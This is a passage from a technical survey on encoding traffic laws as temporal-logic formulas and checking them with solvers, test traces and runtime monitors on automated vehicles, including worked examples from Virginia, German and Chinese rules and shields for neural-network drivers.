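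Some scores do not measure whether a formula matches its source text. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a violation rate of 0%, which means that every trace the generated formula allows also satisfies a given set of safety constraints. A formula that no trace can satisfy would pass the same test, because it allows nothing.

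### Parsing and boundary values

The checks below work for any draft, whether a person or a model wrote it, and it makes sense to run the quick ones first. A parser rejects malformed formulas, and a short script can reject predicates that are not on the list or have the wrong number of arguments. NeuroSTAR, Saha and colleagues' system, does this before any other comparison and sends the error message back to the model for a limited number of retries.

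The next tests should use values on both sides of every threshold, including time limits, as in Klampfl and Wotawa's 41 unit tests. For a rule that requires a 3-second stop, in a recording with 25 states per second, the tests should include stops of 2.96, 3.00 and 3.04 seconds. Another test should end the recording in the middle of the stop, because the formula and the monitor may treat the last state differently.

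Someone who has read the clause but has not seen the formula should write the expected test results, so that the tests do not repeat the drafter's misreadings.

### Rules that never trigger

A rule of the form G (premise → conclusion) is vacuously satisfied on every trace in which the premise is never true. This explains the 100% compliance with the German emergency-lane rule in recordings that contained no emergency lanes.

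Sometimes the cause is only a lack of suitable recordings, but it can also be a fault in the draft. The mistranslation of "at roundabouts and crossroads" is a good example:

G ((at_roundabout ∧ at_crossroad ∧ pedestrian_crossing) → yield)

If the map gives each junction a single type, the first two predicates are never true together, so the rule passes on every drive, even when the car ignores pedestrians. A compliance report would show no violations of the rule.

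A simple test is to replace the conclusion with "false" and run the rule again:

G ((at_roundabout ∧ at_crossroad ∧ pedestrian_crossing) → false)

This version of the rule is violated as soon as the premise is true in any state. If it passes on all the recordings, none of them has tested the conclusion. The engineer can then use a solver to search for a trace on which the premise is true. If the solver finds one, the engineer needs more recordings or a simulation of that situation. If none exists, the premise contradicts itself. The solver's input must state that a junction has only one type, or the solver can return a trace with a car at a junction of two types at once.

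The reverse fault is a conclusion that is always true. To find it, the engineer drops the premise and checks whether any trace could violate the conclusion. One of NeuroSTAR's 107 final formulas for the Virginia driving code was true on every possible trace.

In ASP, a misspelled predicate has a similar effect. If the adaptor supplies "overtake", a rule with the condition "overtaking" never fires, and "not overtaking" always holds. Clingo prints a notice when a condition refers to an atom that no fact or rule can produce. If the monitor suppresses these notices, the misspelling may go undetected for a long time.

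### Pairs of rules that contradict each other

To find true conflicts between two rules, the solver has to search for a situation in which both premises are true but the conclusions cannot both be true. Checking only whether some trace satisfies both rules can miss a conflict, because a trace that triggers neither rule satisfies both.

Take two rules from German motorway driving. A car that passes another on the left must be at least 10 km/h faster, and no car may exceed the speed limit. Let v be the ego vehicle's speed, w the speed of the other vehicle and L the limit:

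v ≥ w + 10 and v ≤ L

No speed v satisfies both conditions when w is greater than L − 10. With a limit of 130 km/h, this happens when the other vehicle is driving faster than 120 km/h. A solver finds the conflict immediately, but a person has to interpret it. The two rules together probably imply that the ego vehicle should not start to overtake, so an engineer might add a rule about starting to overtake and leave the original two unchanged. If the other driver speeds up from 115 to 125 km/h while the ego vehicle is alongside, the two rules still conflict, and the program needs to specify which one takes priority.

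Gaaloul and colleagues run a check of this kind with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true at once. Each of their rules predicts success or failure in a simulated driving test, and the solver searches for inputs to which both a success rule and a failure rule apply.

Checking every pair of rules for conflicts takes 66 checks for 12 rules and 19,900 for 200, which is still manageable for a computer. A pairwise check can miss conflicts among three or more rules. Drafts from a language model need the pairwise check more than most, because the model is usually given one clause at a time. Zin and colleagues found that their drafts captured many "unless" exceptions but did not consistently establish which of two conflicting rules takes precedence.

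### Traces on which two drafts differ

Most lawyers can say whether a driver in a described situation has broken the law, even though few can check a temporal formula. The useful situations to show them are those for which two candidate formulas give different results.

A computer can find traces that distinguish two formulas. For LTL on finite traces, it turns each formula into a finite automaton, which reads a trace state by state and accepts or rejects it at the end. It then builds a third automaton that accepts exactly the traces that the first accepts and the second rejects. Any path from the start to an accepting state of this third automaton gives a distinguishing trace, and the shortest path gives the simplest case to discuss. If no such path exists, and none exists when the two formulas are swapped, the formulas mean the same. The automata can handle time limits by counting states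 at a fixed sampling rate, but they then grow quickly.

NeuroSTAR uses this to improve drafts automatically. Two language models, each run at two randomness settings, write four candidate formulas. For each candidate, the system generates a few traces that only that candidate accepts and a few that it rejects but at least one other candidate accepts. One of the models then judges whether each trace fits the text, and both models use these judgments to revise their formulas. The rationale is that judging a trace is easier than writing a complete formula.

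On the cleaned-up collections, NeuroSTAR beat ordinary prompting with the same models by only 1.6 to 5.4 percentage points on five of six versions, and was 0.7 points worse on the sixth. The sentences in these collections are short, though. One collection averages nine words per entry, and the four first drafts had the same meaning for 86.7% of its entries. Sections of the Virginia driving code average 273 words, and the four drafts had the same meaning for only 25% of them.

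Saha and colleagues ran NeuroSTAR on 108 sections of Virginia law. It produced a final formula for 107 of them, and they excluded one that was trivially true. For each of the remaining 106, two authors judged whether one short trace that violated the formula also violated the law, and a third decided if they disagreed. They judged that it did in 89 cases.

The team acknowledges that this check can reveal a formula that forbids something lawful but does not test what the formula allows. Their showcase formula illustrates this problem.

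### From the Virginia code to a trace

Section 46.2-829 of the Virginia code covers emergency vehicles that approach with siren and lights. Other drivers must move to the nearest edge of the road, clear of any intersection, stop, and remain there until the vehicle has passed. NeuroSTAR's formula, shortened and without its exception for directions from a police officer, is:

G (approaching → F (pulled_over ∧ (pulled_over W ¬approaching)))

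"W" is a weaker form of "until" that also holds if the left-hand side stays true to the end of the trace. The formula seems to follow the law phrase by phrase. It requires that, if an ambulance is approaching, the ego vehicle eventually pulls over and stays there until the ambulance is no longer approaching.

"Eventually" has no deadline, however, and the ambulance may be gone by the time the car stops. A stricter candidate splits the duty in two:

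G (approaching → (approaching U (approaching ∧ pulled_over)))

G ((approaching ∧ pulled_over) → (pulled_over W ¬approaching))

The first formula requires the car to pull over while the ambulance is still approaching. The second requires it to stay there. The shortest trace that separates this candidate from the draft has two states:

| State | What happens | approaching | pulled_over |
|---|---|---|---|
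| 1 | the ambulance comes up behind, and the ego vehicle drives on | true | false |
| 2 | the ambulance has passed, and the ego vehicle parks at the kerb | false | true |

In state 2 the car has pulled over and the ambulance is no longer approaching, so the part of the draft after "F" ("eventually") is true. This makes the "F" formula true in state 1 as well, so the sequence satisfies the draft. It violates the stricter candidate, because the ambulance is no longer approaching when the car stops. The draft would therefore allow a driver to block an ambulance for a kilometre and pull over only after it has stopped approaching.

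In a second trace, the ego vehicle pulls over, drives on while the ambulance is still behind it, and pulls over again just before the ambulance passes. The draft wrongly accepts this trace because the last stop lasts long enough, while the second of the stricter formulas rejects it.

An engineer can describe both traces to a lawyer in plain language and ask whether each driver broke the law. The lawyer would presumably say the first driver did, and might then ask about an ambulance that turns out of a side street and passes within two seconds. The stricter candidate reports a violation there too, although the driver had no time to stop. The law requires drivers to act as quickly as conditions permit, so someone still has to choose a reasonable time limit.

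In the shortest trace that violates the draft, the car has not pulled over when the trace ends. Raters would probably agree that this driver broke the law, so the formula would pass the one-sided check. Showing raters some accepted traces as well would be more likely to reveal the error.

Distinguishing traces also depend on having a candidate that is right where the draft is wrong. If all the drafts share a mistake, no trace separates them. NeuroSTAR stops in that case and returns the common formula, because in the team's tests the models were much more often right together than wrong together. Those tests need references, which the Virginia code lacks. Many of the Virginia errors also came from the shared list of 352 predicates, which another language model had written. The section on aggressive driving lists several kinds of conduct, such as speeding and following too closely. The list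 contained a single predicate for all of them, and the formula became:

G ¬aggressive_driving

No comparison of formulas would reveal this, because every candidate has to use the same list.

### A second encoding of the same rule

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules*, guard against such errors by encoding each rule twice in different styles. Their main example is a Chinese rule against consecutive lane changes, with 10 seconds as the minimum time between two changes in the same direction. In outline, an incorrect version of the formula for changes to the left is:

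G (left → ¬O(0,10] left)

Here "left" is true in the state where the car starts to cross the line on its left. The round bracket excludes the present state, so the formula forbids a change to the left if the car started another within the last 10 seconds.

The second encoding is a state machine that tracks whether the car is driving normally, is crossing a line to the left or right, or has recently changed lanes to the left or right. It reports a violation if a car that has recently moved left crosses to the left again. After 10 seconds, or after a lane change in the other direction, it no longer counts the earlier change.

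Wan and colleagues also wrote down three properties that the formula should have:

- The rule limits the time between lane changes and does not ban a second change.
- Every change after the first counts as a violation, so three changes to the left within 10 seconds make two violations.
- A change in the opposite direction in between means that there is no violation.

They then used TLC, a model checker, which tries every possible sequence of states up to a chosen length. It found a sequence on which the formula and the state machine disagree. Suppose the car moves left at 0 seconds, right at 3 seconds and left again at 6 seconds. The formula reports a violation at 6 seconds because of the change at 0. The state machine reports none, and the formula also fails the third property. The repaired formula ignores an earlier change to the left if the car has moved right since:

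G (left → ¬(¬right S(0,10] left))

For traces of 25 seconds with one state per second, TLC examined 16,666,625 states and found no disagreement between the repaired rule and the state machine. In a driving simulator, the rule then flagged a car that made two lane changes to the right 0.9 seconds apart.

This check is much stronger evidence than a handful of unit tests because it covers every combination within the limits, but it still compares two encodings by the same team. A car that swerves left, right and left again within 6 seconds complies with both, although a rule against consecutive lane changes is arguably meant to prevent this. Wan and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee the state machine's accuracy, but consider it easy to compare with the original rule. The check would be more independent if a second person wrote the state machine from the legal text without seeing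 the formula.

### Recorded traffic

The last check is to run the rule on recorded drives and examine each violation. Some will be real offences, and others will come from a faulty predicate, a wrong operator or an error in the recording. The reviewer should note which. The reviewer should also examine a sample of the passes, particularly those in which the premise was true. For rare situations, the engineer can construct cases that should fail. Manas and colleagues did this with simulated trajectories, some of which obeyed the rules and some of which broke them.

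Having a language model revise a rule until the unwanted violations disappear can go wrong, as a study by Gaaloul and colleagues shows. They started with a rule that predicted when a simulated lane-keeping system would pass its test, and it was wrong in 27 of 198 runs. For each wrong prediction, their method searches for the smallest change to the inputs that makes the outcome match the rule, which shows the model roughly where the boundary between passing and failing lies. All eight model variants produced revised rules that matched all 198 runs.

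The eight revisions varied widely in quality. GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode made small, targeted edits. Other models added limits that the data did not justify, for example turning "above 0" into "between 0 and 8". Experts rated most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's changes as invalid, although its explanation received the top score for clarity. A perfect match with the runs could not distinguish good revisions from bad ones, because the models had received those runs as evidence.

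The paper's illustrative example is odd in a similar way. A rule predicts that the car will pass if the vehicle in front is less than 5 units away. A run at 4.2 fails and one at 4.0 passes, so the method lowers the limit to 4.1. The new limit fits both runs, but a car that followed it as a traffic rule would drive closer to the vehicle ahead.

Gaaloul and colleagues keep the safety requirement fixed and revise only the rule that predicts whether the system will meet it. An encoded traffic law is itself the requirement, so a mismatch with recorded driving is a reason to reread the clause. If only 63% of drivers keep a safe distance, a language model could easily find a shorter distance that nearly all of them keep, but the monitor would then check what drivers usually do instead of what the law requires.

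## Running the monitor on a moving car

A formula that has passed these checks still has to run in a car, where the trace grows by several states a second, sensor readings are sometimes wrong, and a late verdict may be useless.

### From sensor readings to predicates

No sensor directly reports that "the ego vehicle is in the left lane". A program has to work this out from the car's position and the edges of the lane, which come from cameras or a map. Saxena, Grundt and colleagues, in *Towards Runtime Detection of Novel Traffic Situations*, use two comparisons:

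in_left_lane: right_edge < y < left_edge

Here y is the car's sideways position. If the lane runs from 0 to 3.5 metres and the car is at 1.6 metres, the predicate is true. The team's printed formula for a car in the right lane uses the edges of the left lane, presumably by mistake, so a monitor built from it would check the wrong lane.

Most traffic rules need more data. *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes each lane by a number and a type, such as main carriageway, ramp or emergency lane. It represents each lane line as a curve and each vehicle as a box with a position, heading and speed. Its program divides the surroundings into six regions, including front, front left and rear left, and finds the nearest vehicle in each. This geometry determines predicates such as "the car overlaps a lane line", on which the monitor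 evaluates its formulas.

### Why some verdicts have to wait

A monitor on a moving car needs a third verdict, "undecided", in addition to "satisfied" and "violated". Suppose a system has 5 seconds to respond to a new speed limit and has done nothing for 3 seconds. "Violated" would be premature because 2 seconds remain, and "satisfied" would be wrong if the system never responded. The monitor reports "satisfied" only if the rule holds however the drive continues, and "violated" only if the rule is broken however the drive continues, so both verdicts are final.

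The form of a rule determines which final verdicts are possible:

| Form | Example | Can a finite trace confirm it? | Can a finite trace refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G p | always keep a safe gap | no | yes |
| F p | eventually stop | yes | no |
| F[0,5] p | stop within 5 seconds of the start | yes | yes |
| G (p → F[0,5] q) | respond to every change within 5 seconds | no | yes |
| G (p → F q) | respond to every change eventually | no | no |

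A monitor for the last form would always report "undecided". The draft of the Virginia ambulance rule and the warning-only reading of Euro NCAP's 30-second clause, both discussed earlier, have this problem.

Past-time rules avoid most of the waiting. When a car crosses the line at a stop sign, the trace already shows whether it stood there for 3 seconds, so the monitor can decide at once.

### A state machine for a 5-second deadline

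Euro NCAP's speed-limit clause, as formalised earlier, requires the system to adopt or offer a new set speed within 5 seconds of each change in the limit. With "responds" for either action, the formula is:

G (limit_changed → F[0,5] responds)

At 10 samples a second, a state machine with one counter can monitor it:

- **Idle:** no response is due. If the limit changes and the system does not respond in the same sample, the machine sets the counter to 50 and starts waiting.
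- **Waiting:** if the system responds, the machine reports "satisfied" for this change and returns to idle. Otherwise it subtracts 1 from the counter and reports "undecided", or "violated" if the counter has reached 0.

In the two runs below, the limit drops from 80 to 50 km/h at 2.0 seconds. The system offers the new speed at 6.0 seconds in the first run and never responds in the second.

| Time | First run: counter | First run: verdict | Second run: counter | Second run: verdict |
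|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 s | – | no response due | – | no response due |
| 2.0 s | 50 | undecided | 50 | undecided |
| 2.1 s | 49 | undecided | 49 | undecided |
| 5.9 s | 11 | undecided | 11 | undecided |
| 6.0 s | – | satisfied | 10 | undecided |
| 6.9 s | – | no response due | 1 | undecided |
| 7.0 s | – | no response due | 0 | violated |

A response at exactly 7.0 seconds would still be in time, because the interval includes both ends. "Satisfied" applies only to this one change. The "always" rule as a whole remains undecided in the first run, because the system could miss the next change. In the second run the rule is permanently violated, but a practical monitor would log the violation and return to idle to check later changes.

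If the limit changes again while the machine is waiting, the counter keeps running, because the earlier deadline still applies. An engineer who thinks the new limit should cancel the old deadline has to change the formula as well as the code.

The counter also relies on every sample arriving. If the car's network loses one sample in six, 50 steps take 6 seconds instead of 5, and the monitor accepts late responses. Comparing time stamps avoids this.

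The monitor needs very little memory, however long the drive lasts. In a thesis on monitoring drones, Faymonville makes predictable memory use a key requirement because the monitor is itself a critical component. A monitor that stored every state since departure could run out of memory mid-drive.

### Stopping or driving on at an amber light

Aniculaesei and Elhajji (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights*, built a monitor for when a light turns from green to amber. The decision depends on two distances from the stop line. X_C is the shortest distance in which the car can stop safely, and X_0 is the longest distance from which it can still clear the junction before the light turns red. A car that is closer than X_C but farther than X_0 can do neither, and is in the "dilemma zone".

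The study defines both distances only in words. For a worked case at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, suppose that the car reacts after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s². Amber lasts 3 seconds, and the car has to travel 20 metres beyond the line to clear the junction:

X_C = 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 4) = 31.1 m

X_0 = 13.9 × 3 − 20 = 21.7 m

The dilemma zone therefore runs from 21.7 to 31.1 metres. If the car only had to reach the stop line before red, X_0 would be 41.7 metres and there would be no dilemma zone. Between 31.1 and 41.7 metres, the car could then either stop or continue.

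Aniculaesei and Elhajji derived three requirements from the international rules on traffic signals and rewrote them in controlled language. Each requirement is a complete active sentence with one main verb, and "shall" marks it as binding. They then translated the sentences into LTL. In the notation used here, with d for the distance to the stop line, the requirements are:

| Situation | The system shall | Formula |
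|---|---|---|
| red or amber, at the stopping distance | brake progressively | G (((red ∨ amber) ∧ d = X_C) → X progressive_braking) |
| change to amber in the dilemma zone | brake hard | G ((P green ∧ amber ∧ X_0 < d ∧ d < X_C) → X emergency_braking) |
| change to amber, close enough to clear the junction | drive on | G ((P green ∧ amber ∧ d ≤ X_0) → X drive) |

The emergency-braking requirement is stricter than the law it comes from. The international rules let a driver pass an amber light if the car could not stop safely when the light changed. A car 25 metres away at 50 km/h would reach the line after 1.8 seconds, while the light is still amber. Braking at 8 m/s² would stop it in 19 metres on a dry road. On a wet road that allowed only 4 m/s², it would stop about 6 metres past the line, which is probably worse than driving on.

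The progressive-braking formula triggers only when d equals X_C exactly, which will almost never happen because a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres between samples at 10 samples a second. The published code instead tests whether the distance is at least X_C, less a small tolerance. It also tests for red or red-and-amber (the phase before green), whereas the formula tests for red or amber. A light that is already amber when the car first detects it matches none of the printed colour tests.

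The printed code for emergency braking seems reversed. It marks the requirement as valid when the car is in the dilemma zone, and requests emergency braking when the requirement is not valid. The full program presumably resolves this, since the tests found no violations.

The program combines camera and laser-scanner data to find the distance to the traffic light, but the formulas use the distance to the stop line. In Germany the line is 1.0 to 2.5 metres before the light, so the program has to subtract that gap or it will overestimate the distance available for braking.

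#### The simulated tests

Aniculaesei and Elhajji tested the monitor in AirSim, a driving simulator, using a manual driving system in place of an automated driver. In 100 runs on straight roads, the car approached a red light at 30, 50 or 70 km/h and never broke the traffic-light rules. Because these runs targeted red lights, they provide little evidence about the dilemma zone. In the run the study shows in detail, the monitor requested emergency braking during the red phase, although the requirement for a red light is progressive braking.

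The monitor took 40 to 65 milliseconds from detecting a signal to starting the response. Aniculaesei and Elhajji compare this with a limit of 100 milliseconds, taken from a web post by Driveblocks, a company in the field, not from a regulation. The reported times cover speeds up to 13 m/s (47 km/h), but the behaviour tests went up to 70 km/h. The computation probably takes no longer at higher speeds, but the car travels further in the meantime. In 65 milliseconds it covers 0.9 metres at 50 km/h and 1.3 metres at 70 km/h.

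A second experiment tested the car once at each of 27 distances between 1 and 85 metres. The system detected every relevant light within 76 metres and none beyond that. The measured distances were within 0.4 metres of the true ones. With the reaction time and braking rate assumed above, 76 metres is enough to stop from about 82 km/h.

At close range, the system wrongly treated some neighbouring lights as relevant, one or two at 20 to 25 metres and three or four below 10 metres. A car with a green light could therefore brake for a red light that applies to the next lane. In the worked case, part of the dilemma zone lies within this range. Aniculaesei and Elhajji leave rain, fog, dense traffic and real hardware for future work.

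### Monitoring Chinese traffic law in a truck

Yu and colleagues tested their monitor on a real vehicle. The Chinese regulation they used has 49 articles on road traffic, of which 25 concern how a motor vehicle drives. They encoded six articles in MTL, covering speed, following distance, lane changes, driving on a lane line, traffic lights and left turns.

Each formula has a trigger condition and a judgement. The rule on following distance, for example, triggers only when the ego vehicle is on a motorway's main carriageway, behind another vehicle and travelling below 100 km/h. The gap must then exceed 50 metres. The triggers form a hierarchy, so the monitor checks the lane-change rule only after the car has touched a lane line. This saves computation and avoids verdicts on rules that do not apply.

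The team installed the monitor on an industrial computer in a commercial truck and staged three violations on a test road. The monitor detected all three, and each evaluation took about 1.3 milliseconds. This time covers only the computation on data the driving system has already processed, so it is not comparable with the traffic-light monitor's 40 to 65 milliseconds. It suggests that evaluating the formulas takes a small part of the total time.

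For vague terms, Yu and colleagues set thresholds from recorded Chinese traffic. A lane change "impedes" the car behind if, for instance, that car has to brake at more than 0.7 m/s². They derived a minimum gap in metres from these cases:

gap = 13.6 − 3.4 × (ego speed − speed of the car behind)

Speeds are in m/s, and the required gap is limited to between 0 and 50 metres. The ego vehicle needs a gap of 13.6 metres when both cars travel at the same speed, and 30.6 metres when the car behind is 5 m/s faster. If the ego vehicle is more than 4 m/s faster, it needs no gap, so the rule would allow it to cut in 0.5 metres ahead of the other car.

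No threshold completely separated the acceptable manoeuvres from the unacceptable ones. For lane changes, the chosen threshold produced 160 false alarms and 8 misses in 767 cases. For left turns across oncoming traffic, a threshold of 3.4 seconds between the two vehicles' arrivals produced 9 false alarms and 42 misses in 341 cases. Yu and colleagues want few false alarms because authorities might use the verdicts, but their lane-change threshold produced far more false alarms than misses.

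Some of the violations found in recorded traffic are doubtful. About 95% of the monitored vehicles broke the speed rule, mostly because congestion kept them below the minimum speed of 100 km/h. The monitor also flagged a car that crossed the stop line 0.93 seconds after the light turned yellow. At 50 km/h, the car would have been only 13 metres from the line when the light changed, too close to stop. The monitor follows the text of the Chinese article, which exempts only vehicles that have already passed the line, but the driver may have had no lawful option.

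### Monitoring whole scenes

Some requirements are easier to draw than to write as formulas. *Traffic Sequence Charts* are a visual language for such requirements. Each picture shows an arrangement of vehicles and lanes, and a sequence of pictures shows how the scene may develop. An overtaking rule might show the ego vehicle behind another car, then beside it on the left, then ahead. The monitor has to recognise each arrangement and check that they occur in the right order.

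*Towards Runtime Monitoring of Complex System Requirements for Autonomous Driving Functions* (2022) proposes these charts for requirements that draw on the knowledge of lawyers, safety experts and psychologists. *Runtime Monitoring of Complex Scenario-based Requirements for Autonomous Driving Functions*, by Stemmer, Saxena and colleagues (2025), defines how to evaluate a chart on a finite, sampled trace. They report that such monitors are feasible for realistic requirements and can make testing more efficient by assessing behaviour during a run.

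*Scenario-based Monitoring*, a page from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes the technology as an experimental proof of concept. The charts do not solve the earlier translation problems, because every picture still stands for a logical formula with thresholds, and the car must be able to measure everything in it.

### Warning before a violation

By the time a monitor reports "violated", the car can no longer prevent the violation. Predictive monitoring estimates how the drive will continue and warns while the car can still respond. MakSafe does this when a lane splits, making a forecast for each branch, as described earlier.

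In Yu and colleagues' field test, the truck was heading for 60 km/h behind a vehicle that kept to 30 km/h. With the truck at 60 km/h, the gap would shrink by 8.3 metres a second, so a monitor that predicted one second ahead would warn at a gap of about 58 metres instead of 50. The warning would be a false alarm if the truck changed lanes within that second. Yu and colleagues deliberately judge only what has happened, which suits evidence for an authority, but they say that predictions could let the monitor advise the driving system.

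*ProbGuard* (2025), a method for monitoring AI agents, can estimate how likely a system is to miss a deadline set by a rule. One of its rules requires a car to start within 100 time units after the light turns green if the road is clear. If the car misses the deadline, the rule's state machine enters a "violated" state that it can never leave. The method combines this machine with a probabilistic model of the system to estimate the chance of reaching that state.

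Invented figures for the speed-limit counter illustrate the idea. Suppose that of 1,000 recorded limit changes, 980 got a response within 4 seconds, 10 got one between 4 and 5 seconds, and 10 got one too late or not at all. The probability of a violation is 1% when the limit changes and 50% after 4 seconds without a response. A warning at that point would catch all 10 violations a second in advance, but it would also raise 10 false alarms. An earlier warning would leave more time to act but produce more false alarms.

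### When the position is wrong by 0.4 metres

A monitor can evaluate a formula correctly and still give a wrong result if its inputs are inaccurate. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is driving with its centre 1.2 metres to the right of a lane line. Its left side is 0.3 metres from the line, so the predicate "on the lane line" is false. If the measured position is 0.4 metres too far left, the car appears to overlap the line by 0.1 metres and the predicate becomes true. The same error in a neighbouring car's position could make that car appear to be in the ego vehicle's lane and trigger the safe-distance rule.

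One remedy is to add a margin, so that the predicate requires a measured overlap of more than 0.4 metres. An error of this size can then no longer cause a false alarm, but an error in the opposite direction could hide a real overlap of up to 0.8 metres. A more cautious margin would count the car as on the line when its measured distance from the line is less than 0.4 metres. This would catch every real overlap, but it could raise a false alarm for a car up to 0.8 metres away, and even a perfectly centred car has only 0.85 metres on each side.

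Another remedy is persistence, or waiting until several samples in a row agree. Suppose one sample in ten wrongly shows an overlap, and the errors are independent. At 10 samples a second, a single-sample rule would raise a false alarm about once a second, and a rule that needs five samples in a row would raise one about every three hours. The five-sample rule reports a real violation at least 0.4 seconds later and misses overlaps that span fewer than five samples. If one sample in ten also fails to show a real overlap, the first five samples all show it only 59% of the time.

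Yu and colleagues allow a car to stay on a lane line for up to 6 seconds, because 99% of the recorded crossings took no longer. This gives drivers time to change lanes and filters out brief measurement errors, but the monitor would not report a car that straddled the line for 5.9 seconds. In the field test, the truck touched the line at 30 seconds and the monitor reported the violation at 36.

Requiring a result to persist over several samples does not filter out systematic errors. A misaligned camera or an outdated map, for example, can shift every sample in the same direction. The traffic-light system consistently misclassified neighbouring lights below 10 metres, so waiting for more samples would only delay the wrong verdict. A map that assigns each light to a lane would be a better remedy.

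A monitor can also output a probability. If the position errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres and the car's measured overlap with the line is 0.1 metres, the probability that the car is really on the line is about 69%. An alarm threshold of 95% would require a measured overlap of 0.33 metres, or 0.66 metres if fog doubled the standard deviation. This larger margin would reduce false alarms in fog, but the monitor would miss more violations.

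The accuracy of these probabilities depends on the error model. Conformal prediction chooses a margin large enough to cover a set share of the errors in recorded data, so it doesn't need to assume that errors follow a bell curve. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) reports results calibrated at a 10% error level, both for a random moment and for a whole episode. Calibration for an episode is more demanding because a single error anywhere in it counts. The usual guarantee also requires new drives to resemble the recorded ones, and they may not in snow or an unfamiliar country. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) addresses such differences.

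Engineers can also check the data before it reaches the rule. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) places monitors at several points in an emergency-braking system. Data monitors check the sensor signals, network monitors check for faults such as delayed messages, and functional monitors check the controller's behaviour. If the radar reports an obstacle at 80 metres instead of 20, the controller may respond correctly to the false value, so a functional monitor would find no fault. A data monitor could detect the sudden jump in the signal early enough for the car to brake.

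### Storing the data

Saxena and colleagues cite a data rate of about 5 gigabytes a second (18 terabytes an hour) for a vehicle with radar, laser scanners and cameras. Their monitor compares the current scene with a catalogue of known situations and starts recording only when none matches. A compliance monitor could likewise record only around a violation, but it would need a short rolling buffer because the cause may occur several seconds before the verdict.

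Storage is also a legal problem because camera images can show faces and number plates, and a record of a car's movements can reveal where its driver lives. Under Article 5(1) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the operator may use personal data only for specified purposes, may use only the data those purposes require, and may keep it only as long as they require. The article sets no fixed number of days, so the operator has to justify both what it stores and for how long.

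Rakow, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2025), in *From data-compliance to model-introspection*, argue that developers lack a systematic way to store enough data to show whether the car complied, but no more than necessary. They call this lack the "data-justification gap" and propose using the formal rules to derive monitors that need as little data as possible.

The formulas show which signals a verdict depends on. The 5-second rule, for example, needs only the speed limit, the system's response and the time. If a set of rules used 50 signals of 4 bytes each, sampling them 10 times a second would produce about 7 megabytes an hour. But a log of predicates and positions cannot show that a position was wrong by 0.4 metres. To contest a verdict, a driver or manufacturer may need the original images, which also carry the greatest privacy risk. One compromise is to keep the small log for the whole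 journey and store images only for the seconds around a reported violation, although there would then be no images of violations the monitor missed.

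## Using the verdicts to supervise a learned driver

A log of violations helps engineers to improve a car after the drive. To prevent a violation, a verdict has to change what the car does, and it has to come early enough. The possible responses differ in what engineers must know beforehand and in how much time they need:

| Response | What engineers must know beforehand | When the verdict must come |
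|---|---|---|
| Log entry | the rule and the signals it needs | any time, even after the drive |
| Warning to a person | who will respond, and how quickly | usually several seconds before the violation |
| Removing manoeuvres from the planner's options | which manoeuvres the rule forbids in this place | before planning starts |
| Rejecting a planned trajectory | how other road users may move, and a safe trajectory to use instead | before the car starts to follow the plan |
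| Replacing a single action | what each action can lead to before the next decision | within one decision cycle, often a fraction of a second |
| Switching to a simpler verified controller | the states from which that controller can still keep the car safe | before the car leaves those states |

Manas and colleagues describe a planner that removes options in this way. It looks up the rules for the current scene and disables overtaking lane changes in a no-passing zone. A component that blocks or replaces single actions is called a shield. The switch to another controller comes from the Simplex architecture, which *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes as a high-performance controller paired with a verified baseline controller that takes over when safety conditions are threatened.

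### A verdict that comes too late

Suppose the ego vehicle and the car in front are 25 metres apart, both travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and able to brake at 5 m/s². Once a second, the learned driver chooses to brake, keep its speed or accelerate at 5 m/s². The rule requires that the ego vehicle could stop behind the car in front if both braked now. Each car needs 40 metres to stop, so the rule holds.

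The learned driver now accelerates just as the car in front brakes hard. One second later, the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s and needs 62.5 metres to stop. The other car is travelling at 15 m/s and needs 22.5 metres. The gap would have to be 40 metres, but it is only 20.

A monitor that checks the current state once a second reports the violation at this point. Even if the ego vehicle immediately brakes fully, it hits the other car two seconds later at a relative speed of 36 km/h. A monitor that checked ten times a second would report the violation after 0.6 seconds, but the cars would still collide at about 10 km/h. Because the rule contains no margin, a car that breaks it is no longer guaranteed to stop in time.

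A check of the proposed action takes place before the car carries it out. It assumes that the car in front brakes immediately and that the ego vehicle cannot react until its next decision:

| Proposed action | Distance in the first second | Braking distance after that | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| brake | 17.5 m | 22.5 m | 0 m |
| keep speed | 20 m | 40 m | 20 m |
| accelerate | 22.5 m | 62.5 m | 45 m |

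The minimum gap is the ego vehicle's total distance minus the other car's 40 metres. With 25 metres available, the supervisor rejects "accelerate". If the ego vehicle keeps its speed and then brakes, it stops 5 metres behind the other car.

When a shield rejects an action, it can choose the permitted action that the network rates highest, instead of always braking as a simple fallback controller would. For example, if the network gives "accelerate" 70%, "keep speed" 20% and "brake" 10%, and only "accelerate" is forbidden, the car keeps its speed.

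### A shield with a proof

The ABZ conference on formal methods set a highway-driving case study for 2025, with a written specification and neural networks trained in highway-env, a simple open-source simulator. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) models the single-lane case in differential dynamic logic, which describes systems that combine a program's decisions with continuous motion.

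Their controller checks each acceleration much as in the example above. It assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the ego vehicle continues as proposed until its next decision and then brakes at its weakest guaranteed rate. The team used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that this controller never causes a collision, however long the trip. The proof allows the reaction time and braking force to vary within set limits.

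Prebet and colleagues then used the proof to derive a formula that checks the inputs and outputs of a neural network. They used this formula for a fallback controller and a shield. They first had to train a new network, because the proof did not apply to a brake that can accelerate the car. The "brake" command of the supplied networks only lowered a target speed, so at 10 m/s with a target of 20, braking reduced the target to 15 and the car sped up.

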